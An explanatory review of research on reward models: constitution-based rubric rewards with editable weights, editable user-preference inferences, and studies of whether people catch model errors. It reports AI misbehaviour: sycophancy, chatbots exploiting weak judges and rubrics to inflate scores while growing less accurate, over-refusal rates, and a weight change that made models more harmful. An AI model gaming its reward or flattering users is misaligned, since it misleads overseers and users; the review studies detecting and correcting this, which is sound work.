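Gaebler and colleagues worked with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each prompt, they prepared two to nine responses that differed in the behaviour of interest, such as five reviews of a poem with ratings from 1 to 5. The model they were going to train scored each response on the 89 criteria. It then read the whole constitution and ranked the responses by repeatedly picking the one that best followed it from those remaining.

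The reward is r = β·φ, where φ is the list of a response's 89 scores and β is the list of weights. The weights came from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. At each step, the probability of picking a response is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses still available. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first ranks top with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the probability of that ranking is 0.49.

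The researchers fitted the 89 weights to about 800 rankings for each model. Naming the criteria doesn't ensure that the rankings determine a single set of weights. When two criteria nearly always rise and fall together, it is hard to tell how much weight each should get.

As a check, Gaebler and colleagues compared the fitted rewards with five public reward models. On responses to harmful requests, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the public models about as well as the public models did with one another. The reward for GPT-OSS agreed less well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tasks. The researchers point out that closer agreement wouldn't necessarily be better, because reward models trained on human preferences can favour sycophancy.

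### Changing the weights

To change a model's political lean, the researchers replaced its reward with

r′ = r + (β_lean / 2) × σ × (conservative score − liberal score),

where σ is the standard deviation of the original rewards. Suppose σ is 1. A liberal answer has a reward of 5, scores 3 for liberal argument and scores 0 for conservative argument. A conservative answer has a reward of 4 and the opposite scores. At β_lean = 0 the liberal answer wins by 5 to 4, and at β_lean = 1 the conservative one wins by 5.5 to 3.5.

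The researchers selected the response with the highest modified reward for each of 1,000 training questions, then fine-tuned the model to imitate those responses. The candidate responses and their scores stayed the same across settings, so only the selection changed.

The questions covered 25 political topics in the United States. Seven of these, including abortion, guns and climate, appeared only in testing. A separate language model rated each new answer from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). Raising β_lean moved all three models towards conservative positions, including on the seven test-only topics. Gaebler and colleagues compared this effect with the differences among existing models that answered the same questions. The settings they tested covered a range about as wide as those differences, and Gemma and Qwen matched or passed the most liberal and the most conservative of the existing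 models.

A second experiment raised the weights on four helpfulness criteria and left the harm weights unchanged. Its prompts came from a dataset of harmful requests, restricted to cases where annotators had judged the more helpful of two responses to be less safe. All three models became more helpful and more harmful, including on excluded kinds of request such as psychological manipulation. The choice of prompts made this trade-off almost unavoidable, and the helpfulness measure gave full marks for detailed help with a harmful request. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can choose a point on the trade-off by changing one number, but not that the method can make a chatbot more helpful without making it more harmful.

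The two adjustments interfered with each other only slightly. Changing the political weights left harmfulness fairly stable, but raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal, especially a version of Gemma trained to be strongly conservative. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little. On an instruction-following test, Qwen and GPT-OSS generally did worse than before training and Gemma did better. Each of these tests used only 200 questions, and the researchers ran the training once per setting, so small side effects would be hard to detect. They also measured only a few of the 89 behaviours in the reward.

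### Finding and correcting a reward for sycophancy

Under the constitution, Claude should not be sycophantic, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A developer could see the positive weight, object to it by citing the constitution, and change it before training. OpenAI's staff had no comparable number to check before they released the GPT-4o update.

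Gaebler and colleagues tested the correction by asking each trained model to rate a piece of writing from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models. Training used only poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. At the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than for the existing models in the comparison, though it didn't disappear. The researchers attribute part of the remainder to grading errors, since even a very large penalty won't exclude a sycophantic response if the grader gave it too low a sycophancy score.

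This is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because the outcome is a difference between two numbers and doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. The penalty changed behaviour regardless of why the sycophancy weight was positive, which is harder to interpret. In a sum of 89 overlapping criteria, one weight can be positive because others already penalise the same responses, so Gemma's rankings may not have favoured sycophancy overall.

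A developer could also prevent such weights by requiring that no desirable behaviour have a negative weight and no undesirable behaviour a positive one. The results were similar when the researchers refitted the rewards under this rule. They exempted the two criteria for political argument because the rubric doesn't specify which side is right.

### A planted gender bias

The last experiment tested what happens when the preferences are prejudiced. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers took the model's rankings of these recommendations and changed a growing share of them to favour the job that matched the stereotype. Between 52 and 58% of the preferences matched the stereotype before any changes, and all of them did after the largest change. The researchers then fitted the rubric reward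 and five ordinary reward models to the altered preferences, and fine-tuned the chatbots on the responses each one selected.

With the ordinary reward models, the share of stereotyped job recommendations rose substantially as the dose increased. The chatbots also became more likely to recommend films that people of the named person's gender had rated more highly, although no films appeared in training. With the rubric reward, both tendencies changed little at any dose.

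The comparison isn't quite even, because the ordinary reward models trained on 400 job preferences and the rubric reward on 200. The rubric reward also used about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, which would have helped keep its weights stable. It has a structural advantage too, since its criterion for discrimination measures how much an answer depends on someone's gender but not which gender benefits, so no weight on that criterion can specifically reward stereotypes. The reward could learn the bias only through other criteria that happen to correlate with stereotyped answers. For the same reason, a rubric reward can't learn a legitimate preference that its criteria don't express.

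### Recording how each preference came about

Gaebler and colleagues' weights are visible, but the rankings behind them came from a language model's overall impression of which response best followed the constitution. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, broke that judgement into steps a person can check. A language model records the topic of a prompt and nine yes-or-no facts about the prompt and response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn this record into one of five verdicts, ranked from "helpful compliance" down to "harmful compliance", and the response with the higher verdict wins. For example, if the topic is sensitive and the user wants instructions, a refusal counts as justified.

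Software proved that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts. The stored facts were enough to reproduce all 465 preferences in the dataset without calling the language model again. Someone who disagrees with a preference can say whether the fault is in a stored fact, a rule or the ranking of verdicts.

The recorded facts can still be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared the language model's answers about 200 prompts with those of six people. Among prompts where both gave a clear answer, agreement ranged from 76% on whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions to 100% on whether the request was framed as fiction. In all 43 disagreements about step-by-step instructions, the language model answered yes and most people answered no. On a sensitive topic, that mistake can make an unjustified refusal count as justified. The language model also failed to classify 8 of the 22 harmful prompts about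 self-harm because it replied with a refusal or a message of support.

A chatbot trained on the 465 preferences refused 40.8% of safe requests that looked dangerous, down from 45.2% before training. It also refused slightly fewer toxic requests, 85.0%, down from 86.1%. Lyu and Rahmani didn't test whether the records help people find mistakes.

### Exploiting the judge

Rubric scores also come from a language model and can be wrong. In Mu and colleagues' study, four graders, from smallest to largest, judged the yes-or-no statements correctly 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% of the time.

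Training can reinforce these errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on medical and scientific questions, with a rubric written for each prompt. One language model judged the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked them afterwards. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly counted as satisfied and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

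| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the chatbot later lost a quarter of its gain. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of cases, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for only one. Gaebler and colleagues' rule of one behaviour per criterion might prevent some of these errors, though they didn't test that.

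The finding matters for Gaebler and colleagues' method because each of their models graded its own training responses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests of possible judges, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 90% of criteria, but a Qwen3 model agreed on only 62 to 68%. Gaebler and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model and gave it worked examples, so it may not make the same errors. Still, the gap suggests that some models are poor judges of their own responses.

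Developers can look for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the chatbot's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one, and tracking the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. They generate answers with the rubric in the chatbot's instructions, then measure how much less probable the same answers are under the chatbot without the rubric. When this gap stops shrinking, training has probably stopped improving the answers. The signal's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97 in every run. To study such methods, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge, so they know what the chatbot is exploiting and can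 identify when it starts.

### Exploiting the rubric

Even with a perfect judge, a chatbot can satisfy every criterion in a rubric and get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three models preferred the medical chatbot trained with the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained chatbot's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

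The trained chatbot wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. The likely explanation is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can be bloated or subtly false. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would help.

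Gaebler and colleagues' rubric is less one-sided, since many of its criteria describe bad behaviour, including overstated certainty. They accept that a developer cannot directly control any behaviour missing from the rubric, and that training pressure could shift onto it. Cutting the rubric from 329 criteria to 89 adds to this risk, because a behaviour that was rare in the candidate responses could become common after training.

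### Selection is milder than reinforcement learning

Gaebler and colleagues' results showed none of this exploitation, but their training gave the models little opportunity for it. Each model learned from the best of at most nine responses, all written before anyone changed the weights. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot keeps producing new responses, so it can find mistakes that no response in a fixed set triggers. Mu and colleagues used their rules in reinforcement learning with good results, but those rules covered only a narrow set of safety behaviours.

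Gaebler and colleagues say they chose the simpler procedure to isolate the effect of changing the reward, and that stronger training might lead to exploitation. They also argue that their results were far from guaranteed, because changing one weight among 89 overlapping criteria might have had no effect or might have changed the model's behaviour in many unintended ways. In their experiments, it mostly changed the intended behaviour. A developer who wanted to use the same rubric in reinforcement learning would have to test whether this still held, using a judge that had played no part in the training.

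## Letting people edit what a model infers about them

A developer can change a rubric's weights, but the people whose choices train a preference model usually have no way to correct what it infers about them. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a method for doing this, called weights to words. After each choice, the software shows the person what the model would infer, such as "You aren't into action intensity", and the person can reject or change the statement. The researchers measured whether these edits improved the model's predictions and whether people thought the edited model described them better.

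### From reasons to directions

People can only edit statements about things that have names. The method therefore starts by finding a short list of named dimensions and linking each one to the embeddings that the model works on:

1. The software samples 100 pairs of options, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones.
2. For each pair, a language model writes five reasons why someone might choose one option and five for choosing the other. Each reason has to be a general taste, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension", that could apply to many options.
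3. The language model merges the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends.
4. The language model compares pairs of options on each dimension and says which has more of it. It judges every pair in both orders, and the software discards inconsistent judgements. A Bradley–Terry model turns the rest into a score for each option.
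5. Ridge regression finds the direction in the space of embeddings that best predicts those scores.

For films, the dimension of emotional depth runs from the parody *Meet the Spartans* to *The Color Purple*. Other dimensions include humour, suspense and suitability for families.

None of the steps uses people's choices, so the list reflects a language model's idea of what might matter to people. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the list may inherit the language model's biases. Step 5 is also underdetermined, because it fits a direction of 4,096 numbers to the scores of only 100 films. Participants in the experiment chose among those same 100 films, so the results don't show how well the direction for emotional depth would work on other films.

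### Combining choices with edits

For each choice t, let u_t be the list of differences between the chosen and rejected options on the named dimensions. The fitted weights are the θ that minimises

−Σ_t log σ(θ·u_t) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit, and the second is the ridge penalty. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, a set of weights built from the person's edits, and μ controls how strongly.

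To build θ̄, the software shows the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, relative to each dimension's range. It converts each difference into one of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love". Each level has a numerical value. In one version, the person affirms or removes each inference, and a removed inference counts as 0. In the other, the person can pick a different level. The software averages the values for each dimension, then rescales the result to the same length as the weights fitted to the choices alone.

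Suppose a viewer chooses an action comedy over a quiet drama, and the two films differ by one unit each in action and humour. The software proposes that the viewer loves both action and humour. "Love" counts as 1, "prefer to skip" counts as −1, λ is 0.5 and μ is 1. The last column of the table shows the probability that the viewer would choose a humourless action film over a comedy with no action.

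| Viewer's response | Weights on (action, humour) | Action film over comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms both inferences | (0.52, 0.52) | 0.50 |
| Removes the one about action | (0.20, 0.69) | 0.38 |
| Changes action to "prefer to skip" | (−0.10, 0.60) | 0.33 |

The choice alone gives the weights (0.52, 0.52), which have a length of 0.74. Removing the inference about action leaves (0, 1), which the software rescales to the same length, giving (0, 0.74). The new weights, (0.20, 0.69), are a compromise between the two. A viewer who claims to avoid action films still ends up with an action weight close to zero, because they have just chosen one.

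Affirming both inferences changes nothing here, because the software derived them from the choice. With 20 choices, affirming everything could shift the weights, but it would add no information beyond the choices themselves. People add new information only when they remove or change an inference.

The first term grows with every choice and the third does not, so later choices can outweigh an edit. *CLEAR* (2026), which adds an editable written profile to an existing recommender system, instead gives a user's edits lasting precedence over the system's inferences. This prevents the system from relearning a mistake the user has corrected, but makes a mistaken edit harder to undo.

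### Two experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and tests for two experiments. In one, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. The researchers randomly assigned each person to only make choices, to also affirm or remove inferences, or to also choose a level for each inference. They measured accuracy by leaving out one choice at a time, fitting the model to the other 19 and predicting the missing one.

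For people who only made choices, the researchers compared a model using the ten named dimensions with one using ten random directions. For the other two groups, both models used the named dimensions and only one used the edits. The table shows the differences in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
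| Affirming or removing against no edits | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Choosing a level against no edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The gains in the first row are large partly because random directions are a weak baseline. Ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space capture on average 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of the variation among options. The named dimensions capture about 15%.

Principal component analysis is a harder test because it finds the ten directions along which the options vary most. Those ten directions capture about 26% of the variation among dilemmas and 31% among films. Even so, the named dimensions predicted choices better than the principal components for dilemmas and about as well for films. Using dimensions that people can read therefore did not reduce accuracy, and these dimensions seem to capture variation that matters to people's choices.

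Edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. After all 20 choices, the models with and without edits were about equally accurate. Choosing a level conveys more information than affirming or removing, yet it helped less on dilemmas, possibly because θ̄ improves the fit even when people change little. Affirming every inference automatically and measuring the accuracy would show how much of the gain came from people's own edits.

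### Preferred, but no more accurate

After the 20 choices, people in the editing groups saw two summaries of their preferences, one from the model with their edits and one from the model without, and said which was better. Each summary listed the five dimensions they valued most and the five they valued least. There were only ten dimensions, so both summaries included all of them and could differ only in the order of the dimensions and the lengths of the bars beside them. People also rated the accuracy of one prediction from each model, usually for pairs on which the models disagreed.

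The software had to produce these summaries during the session, so the researchers fixed λ and μ beforehand. Those settings gave the edits more weight than proved best for prediction. The table shows people's judgements alongside the accuracy gain at the same settings. Both judgements use six-point scales, and a positive number means the model with edits did better.

| Group | Preference for summary | Difference in prediction ratings | Accuracy gain (points) |
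|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +0.47 | +0.43 | +1.8 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +0.64 | +0.81 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Films, affirm or remove | +1.07 | +0.70 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Films, choose a level | +1.37 | +0.52 | +0.5 (not significant) |

People preferred the edited summaries about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas. But the edits made almost no difference to accuracy for films, and improved predictions more for dilemmas. Asking people only which summary felt right would therefore have suggested that editing worked better for films.

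Several explanations are possible. People may have recognised their own answers, since a viewer who has just removed an inference about action will probably like a summary that puts action lower. The settings may also have hidden the value of good edits. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated viewers with known preferences who gave the right feedback about nine times in ten. At the same settings, even these viewers' edits raised accuracy on films by only 1.2 points.

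It is also possible that the edited summaries described people's wants more accurately than their choices. The owner of the smart pantry would be right to reject "You love Doritos", but the pantry would then become worse at predicting what the owner eats. Predictive accuracy is therefore an imperfect test of an edit too. But the experiments had no independent measure of what people wanted, so people's preference for the edited summaries isn't evidence that the summaries were correct.

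Other studies give more reason for caution. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), 12 people wrote while a meter supposedly assessed their mood. The readings were random, but the median participant called them slightly accurate, and many made excuses for readings that didn't fit. Participants in *Super-intelligence or Superstition* (2024) generally found invented predictions about themselves convincing when told that an AI system had made them. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendations in which people's sense of how well a written profile represented them correlated only weakly with how well the profile worked.

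People's ratings do carry some information. Those who only made choices rated predictions from the named dimensions higher than predictions from random directions, by 1.46 points for dilemmas and 2.17 points for films, and the named dimensions were more accurate in both cases. People can apparently notice large differences between models, even though their approval is a poor guide to small ones.

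### Reasons missing from the list

A person can edit only the dimensions that the software shows. The film descriptions behind the embeddings include the director and the leading actors, but none of the ten dimensions covers them. Someone who picks a comedy for its star can remove the inference that they like humour, but the software will treat this as no preference for humour. They may love comedies and mean only that humour wasn't the reason for this choice.

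This limitation will probably matter more for chatbots. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure and sustainability, but these captured only 6% of the variation among 50 responses, about a seventh of what 15 principal components captured. The dimensions also overlapped more than those for dilemmas, films or wines.

None of the 15 covers accuracy or relevance. The software might infer that the person who asked for an elegant outfit isn't into sustainability, because they rejected the response that put it first. They could remove that inference but couldn't say that the response had changed the subject. The researchers didn't test edits on chatbot responses, so it is unknown whether edits would help there.

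### Asking which features mattered

An earlier approach had people name the features behind each choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, assumed that any feature a person doesn't mention is irrelevant to that choice. Suppose a tenant chooses a bright, quiet flat over a dim, noisy one and mentions only the light. The method swaps the noise levels and adds an artificial choice of a bright, noisy flat over a dim, quiet one, a kind of comparison missing from the tenant's original choices.

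One explanation can produce many such comparisons. If options have six features and a person mentions one, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five. The method also includes questions about which option is better on individual features, such as which mushroom's colour the person prefers.

Peng and colleagues tested this on choices between mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and weight. With simulated people who always answered correctly, the method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference training did. Its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, because there were more irrelevant features to rule out. It also did better on flight bookings, where GPT-4 had to work out the relevant features from real people's descriptions.

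The researchers then recruited 36 people, with 12 answering each of three kinds of question. The results were similar to those of the simulations. People who were asked about every feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only compared mushrooms. People who also described the important features in words did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than the comparison-only group, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

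A bigger limitation is that Peng and colleagues gave participants scoring rules and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so the participants weren't reporting their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can pass on reasons they have been given, which is easier than identifying the reasons for their own choices. If someone forgets to mention a feature that mattered, the method will generate comparisons that teach the model to ignore it.

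*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a way to direct people's attention before they answer. In a study of a coffee-carrying robot, some participants learned which feature the robot's reward left unclear, such as its distance from a laptop, before comparing its movements.

### Inferring a community's reasons from its votes

When asked for their preferences, people may also give answers that sound respectable. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who says they would rather watch *Planet Earth* than *Love Island*. Its method instead infers preferences from votes on Reddit, using 19 attributes. Nine concern style, such as humour and politeness, and ten are general values, such as security and tradition.

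A large language model rewrote Reddit comments to have more or less of an attribute, such as verbosity or sarcasm, and a small model for each attribute learned to tell the versions apart. A preference model then learned how much weight to give each attribute in different communities. It gave high weight to verbosity in r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect thorough answers, and to sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance.

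Across 45 communities, PrefPalette correctly predicted which of two comments had received more net votes 84.9% of the time. GPT-4o, which was not trained on the votes, reached 57.9%. The best earlier trained model reached 83.7%, as did a version of PrefPalette without the attributes, so the attributes added only 1.2 points. Adding information about time to an older model had raised its accuracy by 2.8 points, to 83.7%, which suggests that votes partly reflect when people post. PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from a later period.

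The evidence that the weights describe each community's tastes is also limited. As a check, Li and colleagues report that verbosity correlated with preference at 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. The correlations differ in the expected direction, but both are small. The researchers didn't have people validate the learned attributes directly.

PrefPalette also offers less control than weights to words. A high weight shows that the model attends to sarcasm, but not whether sarcasm helps or hurts a comment. During training, the researchers gradually hid the attribute information so that the finished model could predict without it. A moderator who objected to the weight on sarcasm would have no corresponding number to change in the finished model.

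### Asking what an attribute means

People may describe what they value too broadly for the description to be useful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined the priorities that 1,396 PRISM participants had stated, such as factuality and creativity. A stated priority did not reliably predict whether a participant rewarded the matching measurable feature of the text, such as the density of names and numbers for factuality. It did predict higher ratings for chatbots that other participants considered strong on the same attribute. Concrete requests were more useful for predicting how much participants rewarded length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded longer ones less. But no kind of personal information improved predictions of new choices by more than 0.13 percentage points.

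*Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents Attrify, a system meant to make broad attributes precise. Attrify asks people what they mean by descriptions such as "is interesting" and turns their answers into small programs that score texts. It asks more questions when a description has high "softness", meaning it allows many valid interpretations.

Attrify estimates a description's softness by having a language model write ten ways to apply it, then scoring how much their embeddings differ on a scale from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, Attrify asks for clarification before proposing a program. Between 30 and 65, it proposes one first and then asks. At 30 or below, it proposes one and invites the person to move on. In one example, a teacher wants essays to "take a clear stance", which scores 58, so Attrify might propose a program that looks for a thesis statement in the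 first paragraph, then ask whether the essay must keep to the same position throughout.

The softness measure has reasonable support. In a study with 62 people, descriptions that participants rated as softer also received more distinct interpretations from others (a correlation of 0.73 across 50 descriptions). The software's estimates correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.74.

Attrify showed less benefit. Thirty-two people each spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 with a plain chatbot that proposed programs at every step. Their ratings of the two tools did not differ significantly on any question. Sixteen preferred the chatbot, 12 preferred Attrify and four had no preference. However, Attrify produced fewer near-duplicate attributes, averaging 0.8 per person against 2.1 for the chatbot.

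Clarification often failed to make a description more precise. The softness score rose after 46% of answers and fell after 48%. One participant first asked for strong reasoning, then also required empirical evidence, credible sources and the integration of findings. The score rose from 39 to 62 because each requirement raised further questions about how to measure it.

People accepted 88% of the attributes that Attrify proposed and 91% of those from the chatbot. When Holter and colleagues ran the programs from both tools on 200 essays, 38% of the programs gave more than half the essays a zero. A program can be right to give many zeros, since some qualities are rare, but most of the programs only looked for words on a fixed list, which is a crude test of originality or honesty. The researchers also found that some participants had accepted programs that didn't match what they had asked for,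 though they don't yet know how common this was. They plan to have independent judges compare the requests with the programs without knowing which programs the participants accepted.

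## Whether people notice and correct a model's errors

A person can correct a model's inference only after noticing that it is wrong. People who edited what a model had inferred about them preferred the new summaries even when these were no more accurate, but nobody could check those summaries against a known answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people catch its mistakes. Its four preregistered experiments used flat prices, which are easier to check.

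### Flat prices and visible weights

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. Four groups also saw the prediction of a linear regression, which is a weighted sum of such facts. The regression used all eight facts for two groups and only floor area and the number of bathrooms for the other two. In each pair, one group could see the weights. A fifth group had no model. The rounded predictions were the same in all four model groups for every flat but one, so differences between these four groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

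After practising on ten flats, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two flats were chosen to test whether participants would notice the model's errors. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had, so they priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms $700,000 above an otherwise identical flat with one bathroom.

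People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed theirs, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. On the other trick example, a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than those who had one.

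The later experiments tested possible explanations.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Did people who saw the weights correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Divided all prices by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for estimates before introducing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warned half the people about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

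Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before making their own estimate, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were good at guessing its predictions, so they had probably guessed a high price. The fourth experiment removed the guess and the problem remained, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

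The warning told people that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. It improved estimates whether or not people could see the weights. That fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, because the warning should help people whatever made them miss the problem. Asking people for their own estimate first may be more practical, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which cases are unusual.

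Visible weights were still useful to the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom flat by reading the weights and working out where the model would fail. This would have been much harder with a black box. A developer auditing a reward model can likewise look for a bad rule and then build a case that exposes it. A user checking one recommendation is more like the participants, because they have to judge a particular case while also attending to a list of weights.

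### Explanations that increase agreement

The participants in those experiments saw numbers, but current systems usually give explanations in sentences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts set the correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each listing, and some participants also saw its verdicts based on only the photographs and only the technical details. Some received written explanations. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

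| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled it when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People with the most information made the most correct decisions but caught the fewest of the AI's errors. They did better because they agreed more often with the AI, which was usually right. Always agreeing would have scored 75%, higher than any group's score. If the AI had usually been wrong, agreeing more often would have lowered their scores.

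Showing people the two separate verdicts had almost no effect when the verdicts conflicted. On listings where the verdicts agreed, it raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 71% to 80%, but also cut the rate at which they overruled wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. The AI was right equally often whether or not the two agreed, so their agreement was no evidence that its advice was correct.

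Outside the experiment, a conflict may well be a sign of error. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not find out what a conflict meant. The gain in overall accuracy from showing separate verdicts could also be due to chance. The increase in agreement is better established. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was correct.

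One possible reason is that an explanation describes how the AI reached its verdict but gives people nothing new to check the verdict against. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowdworkers judged factual claims with an AI's help. They overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source, whether or not they had also seen an explanation. What people reported as useful may differ from what improved their decisions, but those who said they relied less on the AI also tended to use the evidence more.

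For a reward model, the closest thing to evidence is an example of what it rewards, such as a response and its rewrite with both scores. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study in which people chose between reward functions for training an AI system. Some also saw examples of behaviour, or a score for how well the function's rankings matched a person's. Most participants (64%) least liked seeing the function alone. One participant said the examples showed which behaviour the function favoured.

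### Telling people where to look

The warning about odd flats worked by pointing out the problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested a similar approach with a learned reward. Twelve people taught a robot to carry a mug across a table by moving its arm by hand. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that left one goal unclear, such as staying away from a laptop. Each participant then gave more demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task as learned so far, and after being told which goal was unclear.

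The researchers then measured how good the robot's movements were under each newly learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range from worst to best. Naming the goal improved the movements by 0.021. They got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. People who watched had a real error to look at, but they often misidentified the goal behind it.

Much of the benefit came from how the software used the demonstrations. After naming a goal, it weighted people's demonstrations on the assumption that they were concentrating on that goal. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the result worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant, though with 12 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five participants preferred being told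 the goal, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

The message in this study always named the right goal because the researchers had created the gap themselves. For real use, Merker and colleagues propose flagging any goal on which the demonstrations vary widely. If a person keeps the mug upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances, they may have forgotten about the laptop or not care about it. The demonstrations would look the same either way, so the robot has to ask which is true.

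### Whether people know their own reasons

Asking people about a model's errors works only if they can answer. A predicted flat price can be checked against the sale price, and the robot study set its goals in advance, so errors could be checked against them. But when a website wrongly infers that a tenant likes quiet, the main evidence against the inference is what the tenant says.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have "little or no direct introspective access" to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers praised the quality of the stockings, and none gave position as a reason for their choice. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

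Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people are asked why they chose something, they work out what would plausibly cause such a choice. Their answers will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither. A tenant who took a flat for its light will probably say so, but one who took a flat because it was listed first probably won't mention the order of the list. An outsider could often guess the same reasons. If a language model is used to propose why people chose something, and it relies on the same common-sense theories they do, it may therefore produce the same plausible reason they give, even when that reason played no part in the choice.

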